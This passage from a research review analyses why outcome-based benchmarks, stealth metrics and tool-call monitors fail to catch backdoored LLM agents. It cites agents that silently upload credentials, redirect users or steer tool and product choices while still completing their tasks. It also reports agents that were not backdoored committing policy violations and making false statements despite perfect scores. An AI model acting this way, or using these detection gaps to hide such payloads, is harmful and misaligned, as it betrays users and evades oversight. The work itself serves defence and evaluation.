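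An outcome check can detect the backdoor only in the top-left cell. Even there, it has to measure more than pass or fail, because the sneaker agents' reward fell but their pass rate didn't.

A backdoor's row in the table depends partly on the test. Any test of translation contains the translation agent's trigger, so only the quality of the translations keeps that backdoor hidden. The SilentCall agent would move up a row if a tester happened to set the system date to the attacker's year, but the tester would probably still see correct work and a reply that doesn't mention the upload.

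Whether a check on the result misses the corruption also depends on what the backdoor makes the agent do. Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to leave its task and go to the attacker's website when triggered. It did so in 69% of tasks and completed only 5% of them. Agents trained to leak data, with the same share of poisoned examples, completed about 14% to 16%. An outcome check on triggered tasks could well have exposed the redirection.

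### When two trajectories end the same way

Let $T$ be a trajectory, and let $F(T)$ be the final answer together with the final state of the environment. An outcome check computes its score from $F(T)$ alone, so the score has the form $C(T)=g(F(T))$, where $g$ is the grading rule. It follows that

$$F(T)=F(T')\ \Rightarrow\ C(T)=C(T')$$

Suppose a coding agent undoes a code change in trajectory $T$, and $T'$ is the same except for an added call that uploads the user's passwords. If both end with the same files and the same reply, every outcome check gives them the same score. A stricter rule or a more expert grader makes no difference, because $g$ has the same input both times.

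Repeating the test doesn't help either. An agent's results vary from run to run, but if they vary in the same way with and without the payload, the two average scores approach the same number. More runs only make the tester more confident that the two agents are equally good, which is true only of their results.

The translation agent's wording may differ from a clean agent's, so it doesn't quite meet the condition $F(T)=F(T')$, but a sensible grader accepts both translations. A check that required one service's exact wording would tell the two agents apart, but it would also fail a clean agent that used another service.

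The argument also depends on what the tester includes in the final state. One of the Kerkoporta payloads changes the user's settings so that later commands also go to the attacker. A benchmark that only runs the project's tests would miss this, but comparing every file on the machine before and after the task would reveal it. The same comparison would miss SilentCall's upload, which copies the user's credentials without changing any of their files. A tester could also record the network traffic, but that would be checking what the agent did during the task rather than the result.

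### How a rare trigger disappears into the average

Now suppose that the payload does make results worse, and that a few of the test tasks happen to contain the trigger. If $w$ is the share of tasks with the trigger and $d$ is the fall in the success rate on those tasks, the expected fall in the average score is

$$w\times d$$

With the trigger in 2% of tasks and a fall of 5 percentage points on those tasks, the average falls by only 0.1 point.

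Boisvert and colleagues report that one of their backdoored agents completed 43.8% of τ-Bench's retail tasks, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 2.7 points over 345 runs (115 tasks with three attempts at each). Even a payload that ruined every triggered task would lower this agent's average by only about 0.9 points, which is far too small to notice against that error. A developer would also have had little reason to look for a drop, because the same model completed only 22.6% of the tasks before it was fine-tuned on the poisoned data.

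If every run is independent, a tester would need about two million runs of each agent for a 0.1-point difference to be twice its standard error. If the tester knew the trigger and ran only triggered tasks, the difference would be 5 points and about 800 runs of each agent would be enough. The number of runs needed grows with $1/w^2$, so a trigger that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many runs to detect.

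Comparing two agents on the same tasks reduces the noise, but not by enough. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes repeated tests of a small coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another, although it had not changed. The agent solved most tasks either every time or never, so the results varied less than they would have if each run were independent. The estimated chance error in the difference between two agents was still 1.4 points, 14 times the effect in the example.

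A backdoor is also hard to find by looking for individual tasks that the old agent solved and the new one fails, because even the same agent's results vary between runs. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface, and the model passed 52.5% of them both times. But about 48 tasks (17.3%) had a different outcome in the second run, and half of those were new failures. If 2% of the tasks contained a trigger, the agent could fail all five or six of them, and they would still be hard to pick out among roughly 24 ordinary new failures.

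When the trigger is a rare string, $w$ is normally zero and the expected fall is zero. *SkillTrojan* (2026) puts its backdoor in an agent's skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code, without changing the model's weights. The agent's accuracy on untriggered tasks stayed near 68.5% even when half of all requests contained the trigger, as expected, because untriggered tasks don't activate the backdoor. A tester who samples mostly ordinary requests is therefore unlikely to find anything wrong.

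### What standard benchmarks reported

Pallakonda and colleagues tested their SilentCall agents on 18 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. Most are question-and-answer tests that don't give the model a command line, so the agent had almost no way to carry out the payload even with the trigger present. The table shows the average score over all 18.

| | 4B models | 8B models |
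|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 55.5 |
| Clean baseline | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Backdoored agents | 45.5–46.2 | 55.4–56.1 |

The 8B agents scored between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model. The 4B agents fell by 5.9 to 6.6 points, but the clean baseline fell by 7.2 points, so ordinary fine-tuning is enough to explain the loss. A buyer might reject the 4B agents for being less capable, but the score wouldn't be a reason to suspect an attack.

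The clean and backdoored agents differ more on individual tests than on average. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, the 4B clean baseline scored 11.1 and the backdoored agents scored 29.4 to 34.0. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, the clean baseline scored 67.3 and the backdoored agents scored 56.6 to 57.5. Pallakonda and colleagues describe a poisoned model as equivalent to the clean one whenever the trigger is absent, but that seems too strong given these gaps. Still, the gaps may have nothing to do with the payload. The backdoored agents trained on twice as many conversations, and the researchers trained only one clean baseline of each size, so it's unclear how much scores would vary among clean models.

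The researchers also separately examined the four benchmarks most likely to show a change in the model's values or honesty. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, and XSTest measures needless refusals of harmless requests. None reliably distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. On TruthfulQA, the original 8B model scored 67.0, the clean baseline 55.3, and the agent backdoored by fine-tuning 55.6. On XSTest, the poisoned models of both sizes did better than the clean ones.

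The exception was BBQ, where the 8B clean baseline scored 92.3 and the backdoored agents scored 84.6 to 86.1. The gap was less than two points for the 4B models. All three backdoored 8B agents scored lower than the baseline, but their results aren't independent, because two of them started from the weights of the third. Pallakonda and colleagues don't explain the gap and say it could be chance. Testing several more clean baselines would show whether it is.

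The first experiments on agent backdoors had similar findings. *BadAgent* (2024) reported that attacked and unattacked agents performed about equally well on clean data, with small differences in both directions.

A careless attacker can still fail this kind of test. Huang and colleagues found six training configurations in which the attack always worked but the agent completed only 0% to 8% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 50% to 69% for the original model. Anyone who tried such an agent would discard it, so benchmarks do limit attackers to producing agents that are good enough for people to use.

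### Why rewarding results leaves the backdoor in place

Developers also use outcome checks to score an agent's attempts during reinforcement learning. One might hope that enough of this training would gradually remove behaviour that doesn't help with the task.

Syros and colleagues used it to repair their Kerkoporta agents, which had become worse at coding after fine-tuning on poisoned trajectories. The scores below are average rewards on two coding benchmarks. The attack success rates are for the payload that reports later commands to the attacker, tested on new repositories.

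| Agent | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, backdoored by fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, plus reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, backdoored by fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, plus reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The 4B agent more than recovered on one benchmark and regained over half of its loss on the other. The 9B agent's scores barely moved. Syros and colleagues' claim that it recovered too holds only if one leaves out runs that exceeded the time limit. Without those runs, it scored 57.8% on TerminalBench-Lite, above the original model's 51.3%, and 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below the original's 59.2%. Leaving them out may inflate a slow agent's scores, since hard tasks are presumably the most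 likely to run out of time. After fine-tuning, the 9B agent exceeded the limit in 92 SWE-bench Verified runs, up from 46.

Fine-tuning itself, rather than the backdoor, may have caused the initial loss. Syros and colleagues compared their agents with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on clean trajectories. They also cite a finding that clean fine-tuning alone lowers small coding models' scores by about five points, and their own agents lost between about five and seven.

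The last column matters most for a defender, and it shows that attack success hardly changed. Boisvert and colleagues found the same thing when they trained a poisoned τ-Bench agent further on 200 clean tasks, with a reward that depended only on completing the task. The agent's task success rate rose from 35.4% to about 45%, while the attack still worked in 99.6% to 99.7% of triggered runs.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a share $w$ of the training tasks contains the trigger, and that the agent carries out the payload on a share $p$ of those. On triggered tasks, let $R_1$ be the success rate when the agent carries out the payload and $R_0$ the rate when it doesn't. If $R$ is the success rate on all the other tasks, the average reward is

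$$J=(1-w)R+w\left[\,pR_1+(1-p)R_0\,\right], \qquad \frac{dJ}{dp}=w\,(R_1-R_0)$$

Training changes the agent's behaviour to raise $J$. If the derivative is negative, the agent earns more reward by carrying out the payload less often, so the backdoor should weaken. The derivative is zero if the training tasks never contain the trigger ($w=0$) or if the payload doesn't affect the result ($R_1=R_0$). An outcome check fails as a test under the same two conditions.

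If the trigger came up during training, a payload that deletes the agent's working folder would make the agent fail those tasks. $R_1$ would then be close to zero, so training would discourage the deletion. An upload that doesn't interfere with the task doesn't lower $R_1$, so training doesn't discourage it, however often the trigger comes up.

Boisvert and colleagues left the trigger out of the training tasks, and the Kerkoporta trigger is a rare string that ordinary coding tasks would rarely contain, so neither experiment tested what happens when the trigger is present and the payload is harmless to the task. In that case, the derivative is zero and the reward wouldn't train the backdoor away, but training for other purposes could still disrupt it by accident.

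### Agents with no backdoor can also score well and break the rules

The same weakness appears in tests of ordinary agents. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) studied τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk that scores an agent 1 if it leaves the database in the right state and tells the customer the right thing. They built AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check each step the agent takes against them.

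In one example, a customer with seven flight reservations asks the agent to cancel those that clash. The agent cancels the right two and gets a perfect score from the benchmark. AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100 because the agent never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations, wrote to the customer while making tool calls, and offered opinions about the new itinerary.

Of the 58 trajectories in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. But AgentPex found 723 violations across all of Claude's trajectories, successful or not, and 449 of them were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbid this, but it seems harmless. The share of successful trajectories with a serious violation is probably much lower than 83%.

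Some of the other violations matter more. In seven instances, OpenAI's o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity, which neither Claude nor GPT-4.1 did. The benchmark's success rates did not reflect this difference, because they were similar for all three models, between 37.5% and 41.4%.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches the correct final state by violating procedure. They tested three models on τ-Bench and had GPT-5 judge each trajectory on six requirements. The agent had to follow the company's policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. The stricter score counts a task as a success only if the agent completed it and met all six requirements:

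$$U'=U\cdot I_1\cdot I_2\cdots I_6$$

Here $U$ is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and each $I$ is 1 if the agent met that requirement and 0 otherwise.

| Agent | Retail, ordinary score | Retail, stricter score | Airline, ordinary score | Airline, stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

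Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. On retail tasks, Mistral ranked above Kimi by the ordinary score but below it by the stricter score, which counts violations.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline trajectories that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with it about 94% to 95% of the time. The judge therefore seldom raised false alarms, but this review did not measure how many violations it missed. The strict score also treats all violations alike, so an agent fails whether it misquotes a refund rule or carries out a forbidden refund. Many of the violations were false statements to the customer rather than hidden tool calls.

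Nobody had put a backdoor in any of these agents. An outcome check misses their violations, just as it misses a harmless-looking payload, because the final state is correct. A developer who kept only these agents' successful trajectories as training data would also keep the successful ones that contain violations.

### What outcome checks do well

Outcome checks are still a reasonable way to measure whether an agent can do its job. Once somebody has written down the correct result, software can compare it with the agent's result almost instantly and get the same answer every time. AgentPex, by contrast, needs about nine calls to a language model, 139 seconds and two cents for each trajectory. That's affordable for a few hundred trajectories, but a company with thousands a day would also have to decide which warnings deserve attention. Sharma and colleagues worry that developers would start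 to ignore the warnings. They also point out that AgentPex can penalise one mistake several times, because the rules it extracts overlap.

Writing down the correct result takes work too. The 93 τ²-bench tasks in the AgentPex study came with 1,145 handwritten criteria, about 12 per task. But developers can reuse these criteria for every agent they test.

Checking a result against reference answers is unreliable if an attacker can change those answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons both the training data and a benchmark's answers. The backdoored behaviour then matches the "correct" answers and can raise the model's score. A developer who writes their own tests avoids this problem.

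Another advantage of outcome checks is that they can accept solutions their designers never thought of. A check that compares the agent's steps with an expected plan may penalise a good shortcut. AgentPex, for example, predicts a plan and marks the agent down for skipping any step in it, even an unnecessary one. Outcome checks can also reject valid solutions. Cao and colleagues found τ-Bench tasks whose definitions left out a legitimate way of helping the customer, so an agent that took it ended with the "wrong" database and failed. Still, there are usually far fewer acceptable results than acceptable ways of reaching them, so results are easier to specify in advance.

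Reading the trajectory is also a poor substitute for checking whether the task succeeded. Sharma and colleagues used one of AgentPex's scores, which measures how well an agent follows the rules for its replies, to predict which agents had failed. At the cutoff they report, the score identified only 48% of the failures. Some mistakes, such as a wrong database entry, may leave no sign in the conversation, but a direct check of the database finds them easily.

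## How stealth is measured

A backdoor's stealth depends on who is observing the agent. The SilentCall agent hides its upload from a user who reads only its replies, but anyone who reads its commands can see the upload in full. Researchers use at least five measures of stealth, each suited to a different observer.

| Measure | Formula | Observer | Measured for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on clean tasks | $\Pr(\text{task done}\mid\text{no trigger})$, compared with a clean baseline | Someone running benchmarks | Nearly every attack |
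| False-trigger rate | $\Pr(\text{payload}\mid\text{no trigger})$ | An ordinary user | SilentCall, Back-Reveal, Kerkoporta, Chain-of-Trigger, sneaker attacks |
| Task success under the trigger | $\Pr(\text{task done}\mid\text{trigger})$ | A user who checks results | Translation and sneaker attacks |
| Mention in the reply | $\Pr(\text{mention}\mid\text{trigger})$ | A user who reads the summary | SilentCall |
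| Pairing with the legitimate call | $\Pr(\text{correct call}\mid\text{payload and trigger})$ | A reviewer skimming the log | SilentCall |

Two papers can both report a stealthy backdoor and mean different things by "stealthy." Syros and colleagues define stealth as the false-trigger rate when they set out the attacker's aims, but in their experiments they measure it by comparing the agent's score on coding benchmarks with the original model's. Boisvert and colleagues call a successful attack stealthy if the agent still completes its tasks at a high rate.

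### What each observer could notice

A false-trigger rate of zero is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Syros and colleagues ran each Kerkoporta agent only about 100 times without the trigger. An agent that misfires in 3% of such runs still has about a 5% chance of showing no misfires in 100. At 50 requests a day, its user would see more than one unexplained call daily on average. With 1,000 runs, the misfire rate that has the same chance of going undetected falls to about 0.3%.

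The misfire rate also depends on how randomly the software picks the model's next token. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their smaller fine-tuned agent misfired in 0.3% of conversations when it always took the most probable token, but in about 1.3% at a moderately random setting. A user at that setting has roughly four times as many chances to notice a problem.

The mention rate can make an attack look stealthier than it is. Pallakonda and colleagues divide the number of replies that mention the upload by the number of all triggered conversations, including any in which the agent never made the call. This hardly matters for SilentCall, because its agents made the call almost every time. But if another agent carried out its payload in only 10% of triggered runs and mentioned it every time, its mention rate would be 10%, even though every affected user would learn of the attack. Dividing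 by only the runs in which the agent carried out the payload would give 100%.

Pairing matters only if the reviewer sees the expected command and moves on, but measuring it is still useful alongside the mention rate. No SilentCall reply in the main test mentioned the upload, so every run with a paired call would get past both a user who reads the summary and a reviewer who skims the log.

A log also contains failed attacks, which an attack success rate leaves out. Syros and colleagues separately report how often an agent tried to carry out its payload. At the lower poison rate, their 4B agent tried to change the user's settings in 41.3% of triggered runs in new repositories, but succeeded in only 32.7%, because it sometimes wrote the command incorrectly. In the 8.6% of runs where it tried and failed, the attacker gained nothing, and the attack was less stealthy because it still left a suspicious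 command in the log.

None of the five measures tests whether someone reading the agent's written reasoning would notice the attack. The Kerkoporta agents acknowledge the trigger in that reasoning. Syros and colleagues tested whether the attack would work without these acknowledgements by removing them from the poisoned training examples and keeping everything else the same. In new repositories, attack success fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B agent and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B agent. On tasks similar to the training data, the 9B agent still succeeded 60.9% of the time, so the acknowledgement may matter mainly for transferring the behaviour to unfamiliar settings.

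With this training method, an attacker has to choose between a backdoor that works in new places and one that leaves no sign in the reasoning. Other methods may avoid this choice. Syros and colleagues cite work in which researchers gradually trained a model to produce the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless, and they suggest that a similar approach might work for coding agents.

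### How often the attack and the task both succeed

A user who checks results will miss the attack only if the agent carries out the payload and completes the task. Most papers report how often each happens, but not how often both happen in the same run.

Let $A$ be the share of triggered runs in which the attack succeeds, $S$ the share in which the agent completes the user's task, and $J$ the share in which it does both. If $A$ and $S$ come from the same runs, then

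$$\max(0,\ A+S-1)\ \le\ J\ \le\ \min(A,\ S)$$

The upper limit holds because $J$ can't be larger than either $A$ or $S$. The lower limit holds because two groups of runs whose shares add up to more than 100% must overlap by at least the excess.

Boisvert and colleagues found on τ-Bench that the attack succeeded in roughly 97% of runs and the agent completed roughly 40% of its tasks. With those rates, $J$ must lie between about 37% and 40%, so its exact value hardly matters. But if both rates are 50%, $J$ could be anything from 0% to 50%. At 50%, every user the agent attacks gets a finished task, while at 0% they all get failed tasks and have a reason to find out what went wrong.

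The two outcomes probably aren't independent, so $J$ may differ from the 25% that multiplying their rates would give. A payload can disrupt the task, which makes $J$ smaller. But an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the page or tool output that contains the trigger, so the runs in which it attacks may be the ones that were going well, which would make $J$ larger.

The distance between the limits is the smallest of $A$, $S$, $1-A$ and $1-S$, so the limits are close together whenever either rate is near 0% or 100%. The sneaker experiments by Yang and colleagues include both cases. They measured attack success and the pass rate on the same 100 requests, so the limits apply if both figures come from the same runs.

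| Sneaker attack | Attack success | Pass rate | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack, 5 poisoned trajectories | 37% | 81% | 18–37% |
| Query-Attack, 50 poisoned trajectories | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Observation-Attack, 5 poisoned trajectories | 17% | 82% | 0–17% |
| Observation-Attack, 50 poisoned trajectories | 78% | 89% | 67–78% |

The strongest Query-Attack always succeeded, so every completed purchase was also a successful attack. For the weakest Observation-Attack, the published figures are consistent with the agent failing to complete the purchase every time it favours the brand, or with it never failing in those cases.

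The τ-Bench results show what can go wrong when task success and attack success are measured on different runs. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter agent completed 35.4% of tasks, and the attack succeeded 99.68% of the time. Boisvert and colleagues' standard errors fit 345 runs for task success but only about 312 for attack success. They probably counted attack success only in runs where the trigger entered the agent's context, which would leave out about 33 runs.

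If all of these figures come from one set of 345 runs, the agent completed the task in about 122 runs and carried out the payload in about 311. It therefore did both in 88 to 122 runs, or 26% to 35%. Putting the two percentages directly into the formula gives a range of 35.1% to 35.4%, which is far too narrow. The definition of task success also doesn't specify whether the trigger was present in those runs. If it wasn't, the figures don't usefully limit $J$.

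### The accuracy figures in BackdoorAgent

*BackdoorAgent*, a test framework from January 2026, seems to avoid this problem because it reports accuracy alongside attack success and defines accuracy as task success "on the same triggered executions". It covers four applications: Agent QA answers questions using stored documents, Agent Code writes and runs programs, Agent Web uses websites, and Agent Drive controls a vehicle.

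The attacks corrupt the agent's plan, the memory it retrieves, or the output of its tools. They change the software around the model but not its weights, so the results mostly concern something closer to prompt injection than to a trained backdoor. The measurements are still relevant because anyone testing a trained backdoor has to compare the same two rates.

The table gives one example of a highly successful attack on each application. The last column is the lower limit on $J$, assuming both rates come from the same runs.

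| Application and model | Attacker's aim | Test of accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA, GPT-5 mini | A wrong answer | Correct answer | 93.48% | 57.38% | 50.9% |
| Code, Qwen2.5-72B | A destructive operation | Program passes its tests | 88.34% | 75.89% | 64.2% |
| Web, Gemini 3 Flash | A wrong action, such as buying the wrong item | Correct final state of the page | 98.74% | 97.47% | 96.2% |
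| Drive, GPT-5 mini | Unsafe control, such as a sudden stop | Safe driving that reaches the goal | 95.24% | 47.98% | 43.2% |

Only the Code result makes sense. An agent can delete a database and still write a program that passes its tests, and in this example accuracy was 2.6 points below the clean figure of 78.45%. The QA figures would require the agent to give both the attacker's wrong answer and the correct answer to the same question in at least half of the runs, which is impossible. The Web agent would have to do the wrong thing and still end in the right state almost every time.

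In the QA example, the 93.48% attack success rate fits 43 successes in 46 runs, while the 57.38% accuracy fits 105 correct answers in 183. Several other QA results fit the same totals. Accuracy may therefore come from a larger set of questions than attack success does, possibly including many that the attack didn't affect. Alternatively, the researchers may have counted an attack as successful when the agent showed some sign of the attacker's influence, even if its final answer was right. In either case, the accuracy figure doesn't measure how often an attacked agent's answer is correct.

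*BackdoorAgent* argues that high attack success often leaves accuracy intact, and gives a QA agent built on Kimi K2 as an example. According to the paper's discussion, one attack on this agent succeeded 79.83% of the time while accuracy was 73.77%, slightly above the clean agent's 71.25%. But the results table lists 56.39% accuracy for that attack, and 73.77% for a different attack that succeeded 54.35% of the time. Going by the table, the more successful attack lowered the agent's accuracy by about 15 points, enough to show up on a benchmark.

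The best-known figures from *BackdoorAgent* are average attack success rates, although the abstract calls them "trigger persistence", wording that the version published in July 2026 keeps. That term suggests the share of runs in which a trigger's influence lasts through later steps. For GPT models, the abstract reports 43.58% in planning attacks, 77.97% in memory attacks and 60.28% in tool attacks. The results section presents the same three numbers as average attack success rates, and averaging the individual rates for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini reproduces them.

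The three averages also leave out a lot of detail. None of them includes Agent Web, where attacks on GPT-4o mini almost always failed. Including those tests would lower the figures to about 37%, 68% and 52%. The planning figure comes from a single attack method, and the tool figure combines one method that succeeded 88% of the time with another that succeeded 33%. Measuring persistence would require counting how many steps after the trigger still show its effect, which should be possible with the recorded trajectories.

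### When a clean agent also prefers some tools

Most of these measures don't suit an attack that substitutes one tool for another, such as the attacker's preferred translation service for the usual one. There is no extra call for the agent to mention or to pair with a legitimate one, and a reply that names the translation service wouldn't alarm the user. A single password upload is suspicious if a clean agent never uploads passwords, but a clean agent may sometimes call the attacker's preferred translator, so the attack appears only as an increase in how often the agent calls it.

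The clean rate is as important as the attack success rate, and both must count the same behavior, either exclusive use of the tool or at least one call to it.

A clean rate is hard to establish because it depends on details unrelated to the tools' quality. Blankenstein and colleagues measured how much the order of the tool list affected the choices of seven untampered models, using the same scale as for their measurements of preferences for particular tools. The effect ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3-235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. With five tools on the list, a score of 0.50 could mean that the model picks the first tool about 70% of the time.

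DeepSeek's model had the weakest preferences for particular tools and the strongest for positions in the tool list. Across the results, models relied more on list order when no tool clearly dominated. A tester who doesn't rotate the list could therefore mistake the effect of a harmless reordering for a backdoor, especially in a model that otherwise seems fair.

Untampered shopping agents favor some products over others. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed models a simulated shop page with eight products and asked them to choose one for a typical person. An even split would give each product 12.5% of the purchases. Among fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Among staplers, some brands never sold.

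Some of these differences may reflect reasonable judgements about price, ratings and reviews, but favouring a product for its position on the page is harder to defend. The researchers shuffled the products at random and estimated how much each position helped. Their estimates imply that, from eight identical products, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner about 37% of the time and the one in the bottom right about 4%. Claude preferred the middle columns, and Gemini leaned towards the right. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference.

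Clean agents also make purchases that look suspicious. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Poor choices are therefore weak evidence of steering unless they are more frequent than a clean agent's.

Even a carefully measured clean rate can go out of date. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales moved substantially between products, and the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. Sellers can also change the rate. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions to attract AI buyers, which raised the products' market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer. A cautious attacker might aim for a rise of about that size, but this one involved no poisoned data.

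### How many requests a tester needs

The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from any of these experiments. Suppose a clean agent is known to pick one of three translation tools a third of the time, and a tester wants to know whether another agent picks it more often. Let $c$ be the clean rate and $r$ the other agent's true rate. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, allowing for a change in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The number of requests needed is approximately

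$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{c(1-c)}+0.84\sqrt{r(1-r)}}{r-c}\right)^2$$

If poisoning raises the rate to 60%, the tester needs about 26 requests. If it raises the rate to only 40%, the tester needs about 400, or roughly 16 times as many, because the rise is a quarter as large.

The formula requires a known clean rate, which testers seldom have. A tester with a clean agent can measure both agents' rates, but detecting the larger rise then takes about 54 requests to each agent, and detecting the smaller one takes about 820 to each. The clean agent should use the same version of the model and have the same tools, listed in the same order with the same descriptions.

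A rough measurement of the clean rate is better than a guess. Suppose an untampered model picks the tool 45% of the time, which would be unremarkable given the preferences that Blankenstein and colleagues found. A tester who assumed an even split and sent 400 requests would almost certainly conclude that someone had tampered with the model.

An attacker who accepts a small advantage is harder to detect and can still gain many calls. Raising a tool's share from a third to 40% would bring its owner about 67,000 extra calls for every million translations. Halving that rise would halve the extra calls, but a tester would need about four times as many requests to detect it.

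## What checks on the actions can and cannot detect

A process check examines the steps an agent takes, including its tool calls. It is most likely to catch a backdoor that adds a call, because the call has to appear in the trajectory to do harm.

### SilentCall's two-stage monitor

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each of the SilentCall agents' tool calls before it runs. Its first stage is a small classifier, with 66 million parameters, that labels each call safe, warning or critical according to its estimated danger. The classifier receives the tool's name and the input the agent is about to send, but not the conversation. Critical calls go to the second stage, a general-purpose language model called the judge. The judge reads the conversation and decides whether the call serves the user's request or is a proportionate step towards it. If not, the monitor blocks the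 call.

The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands from the conversations they had used to train the backdoored agents. Of these, 3,181 were the malicious upload and 6,826 were legitimate.

| Monitor | Uploads detected | Legitimate calls blocked | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
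| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

With a judge, the monitor blocks a call only if both stages object to it:

$$P(\text{blocked})=P(\text{critical})\times P(\text{unwarranted}\mid\text{critical})$$

Adding a judge can therefore only reduce the number of blocked calls, which helps when the calls are legitimate. The classifier labelled 16.35% of legitimate calls critical, and Qwen3.5-2B rejected about a tenth of those. The classifier's false alarms included harmless look-ups that it had misjudged and powerful operations, such as changing permissions, that only the conversation could justify.

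A poor judge can also release malicious calls. Qwen3.5-0.8B let through two uploads that the classifier had caught, in conversations where the user happened to be asking about credentials. The two larger judges blocked both.

The average delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use. In the test, 43% of calls went to the judge, but three quarters of those were malicious. If nearly all calls were legitimate, about 16% would go to the judge, and the average time with Qwen3.5-2B would fall from 520 ms to roughly 200 ms.

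False alarms are a bigger problem. An agent that runs 200 commands a day would have three or four legitimate ones blocked. If one call in 10,000 were malicious, there would be about 173 false alarms for every correct one, and users might well start to approve blocked calls without reading them. SilentCall would be easier to notice once its trigger date arrived, because the same alarm would recur in almost every conversation.

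The 100% detection rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every malicious call carried the same payload. The classifier's input doesn't include the conversation, so it scored the same input 3,181 times with the same result, which amounts to one success. The judge's result is stronger evidence, since its input included the payload in thousands of different conversations.

The classifier had not seen this command in training, which is encouraging. But its training labels did treat credential theft as critical, so the payload was of a familiar type. A less blatant call, such as Back-Reveal's leak disguised as a search, might get a milder label and never reach the judge. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the monitor on a variety of payloads.

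The judge's accuracy also depends on how randomly it chooses tokens. In the main tests, it always chose its most probable next token. In an earlier test with more random choices, detection was lower, at 73%, and false positives were higher, at 29%. The judge can also give a wrong explanation for a correct verdict. Qwen3.5-2B correctly blocked one call but justified the block by naming a destination that didn't appear in the call.

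### Sampling at high temperature

The monitor works while the agent is running. Someone who has the model's weights can also look for the payload beforehand, without knowing the trigger, by making the model's choices more random. The setting that controls this is called temperature. If $\pi(x)$ is the model's ordinary probability of choosing token $x$ next, then at temperature $T$ the probability becomes

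$$\pi_T(x)=\frac{\pi(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y \pi(y)^{1/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose that at $T=1$, without the trigger, a backdoored agent is 10,000 times as likely to stop after the legitimate call as to begin an extra one. At $T=2$ it is only 100 times as likely to stop.

Pallakonda and colleagues ran each backdoored agent ten times on 1,000 untriggered requests. At a sampling temperature of $T=2$, the upload appeared in 2.1% to 4.1% of runs, compared with at most 0.6% when the agents always chose the most probable token. The clean baselines never produced it in 12,000 runs at high temperatures. The researchers propose flagging any model that produces the payload in more than 0.5% of 3,000 runs at $T=2$. This rule would flag all six backdoored agents and neither clean baseline.

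However, the researchers recognised the upload by searching for text they already knew, and a real defender wouldn't know what text to search for. The defender could use the classifier instead, but it labels about 16% of legitimate commands critical even at normal temperatures. Without a clean model for comparison, the defender could easily miss an extra 2% to 4%. The agents also make more ordinary mistakes at $T=2$, which might cause further false alarms. The full monitor would probably work better than the classifier alone, but the researchers haven't tested either on unknown payloads.

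The third detector compares weights instead of actions. Fine-tuning moved the backdoored models' weights further from the original than it moved the clean baselines' weights. The largest measured shift was 2.2 times the clean baseline's for the 4B model and about 1.5 times for the 8B model. To make this comparison, a defender has to train a clean model in the same way as the suspect one. A large model repository could do that if the publisher had described the training honestly, but most users couldn't.

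Boisvert and colleagues tested a different weight-based method, Watch the Weights, which monitors the model for unusual internal activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed it. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. They attribute these false alarms to the clean data used to set the method's normal range, which differed too much from the test tasks.

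### Why guardrails and judges missed other leaks

Guardrail models are language models trained to flag unsafe text. Boisvert and colleagues used four of them to screen training data that contained a leak to an outside server. The table shows the share of poisoned data each model flagged, with the share of clean data it flagged in brackets.

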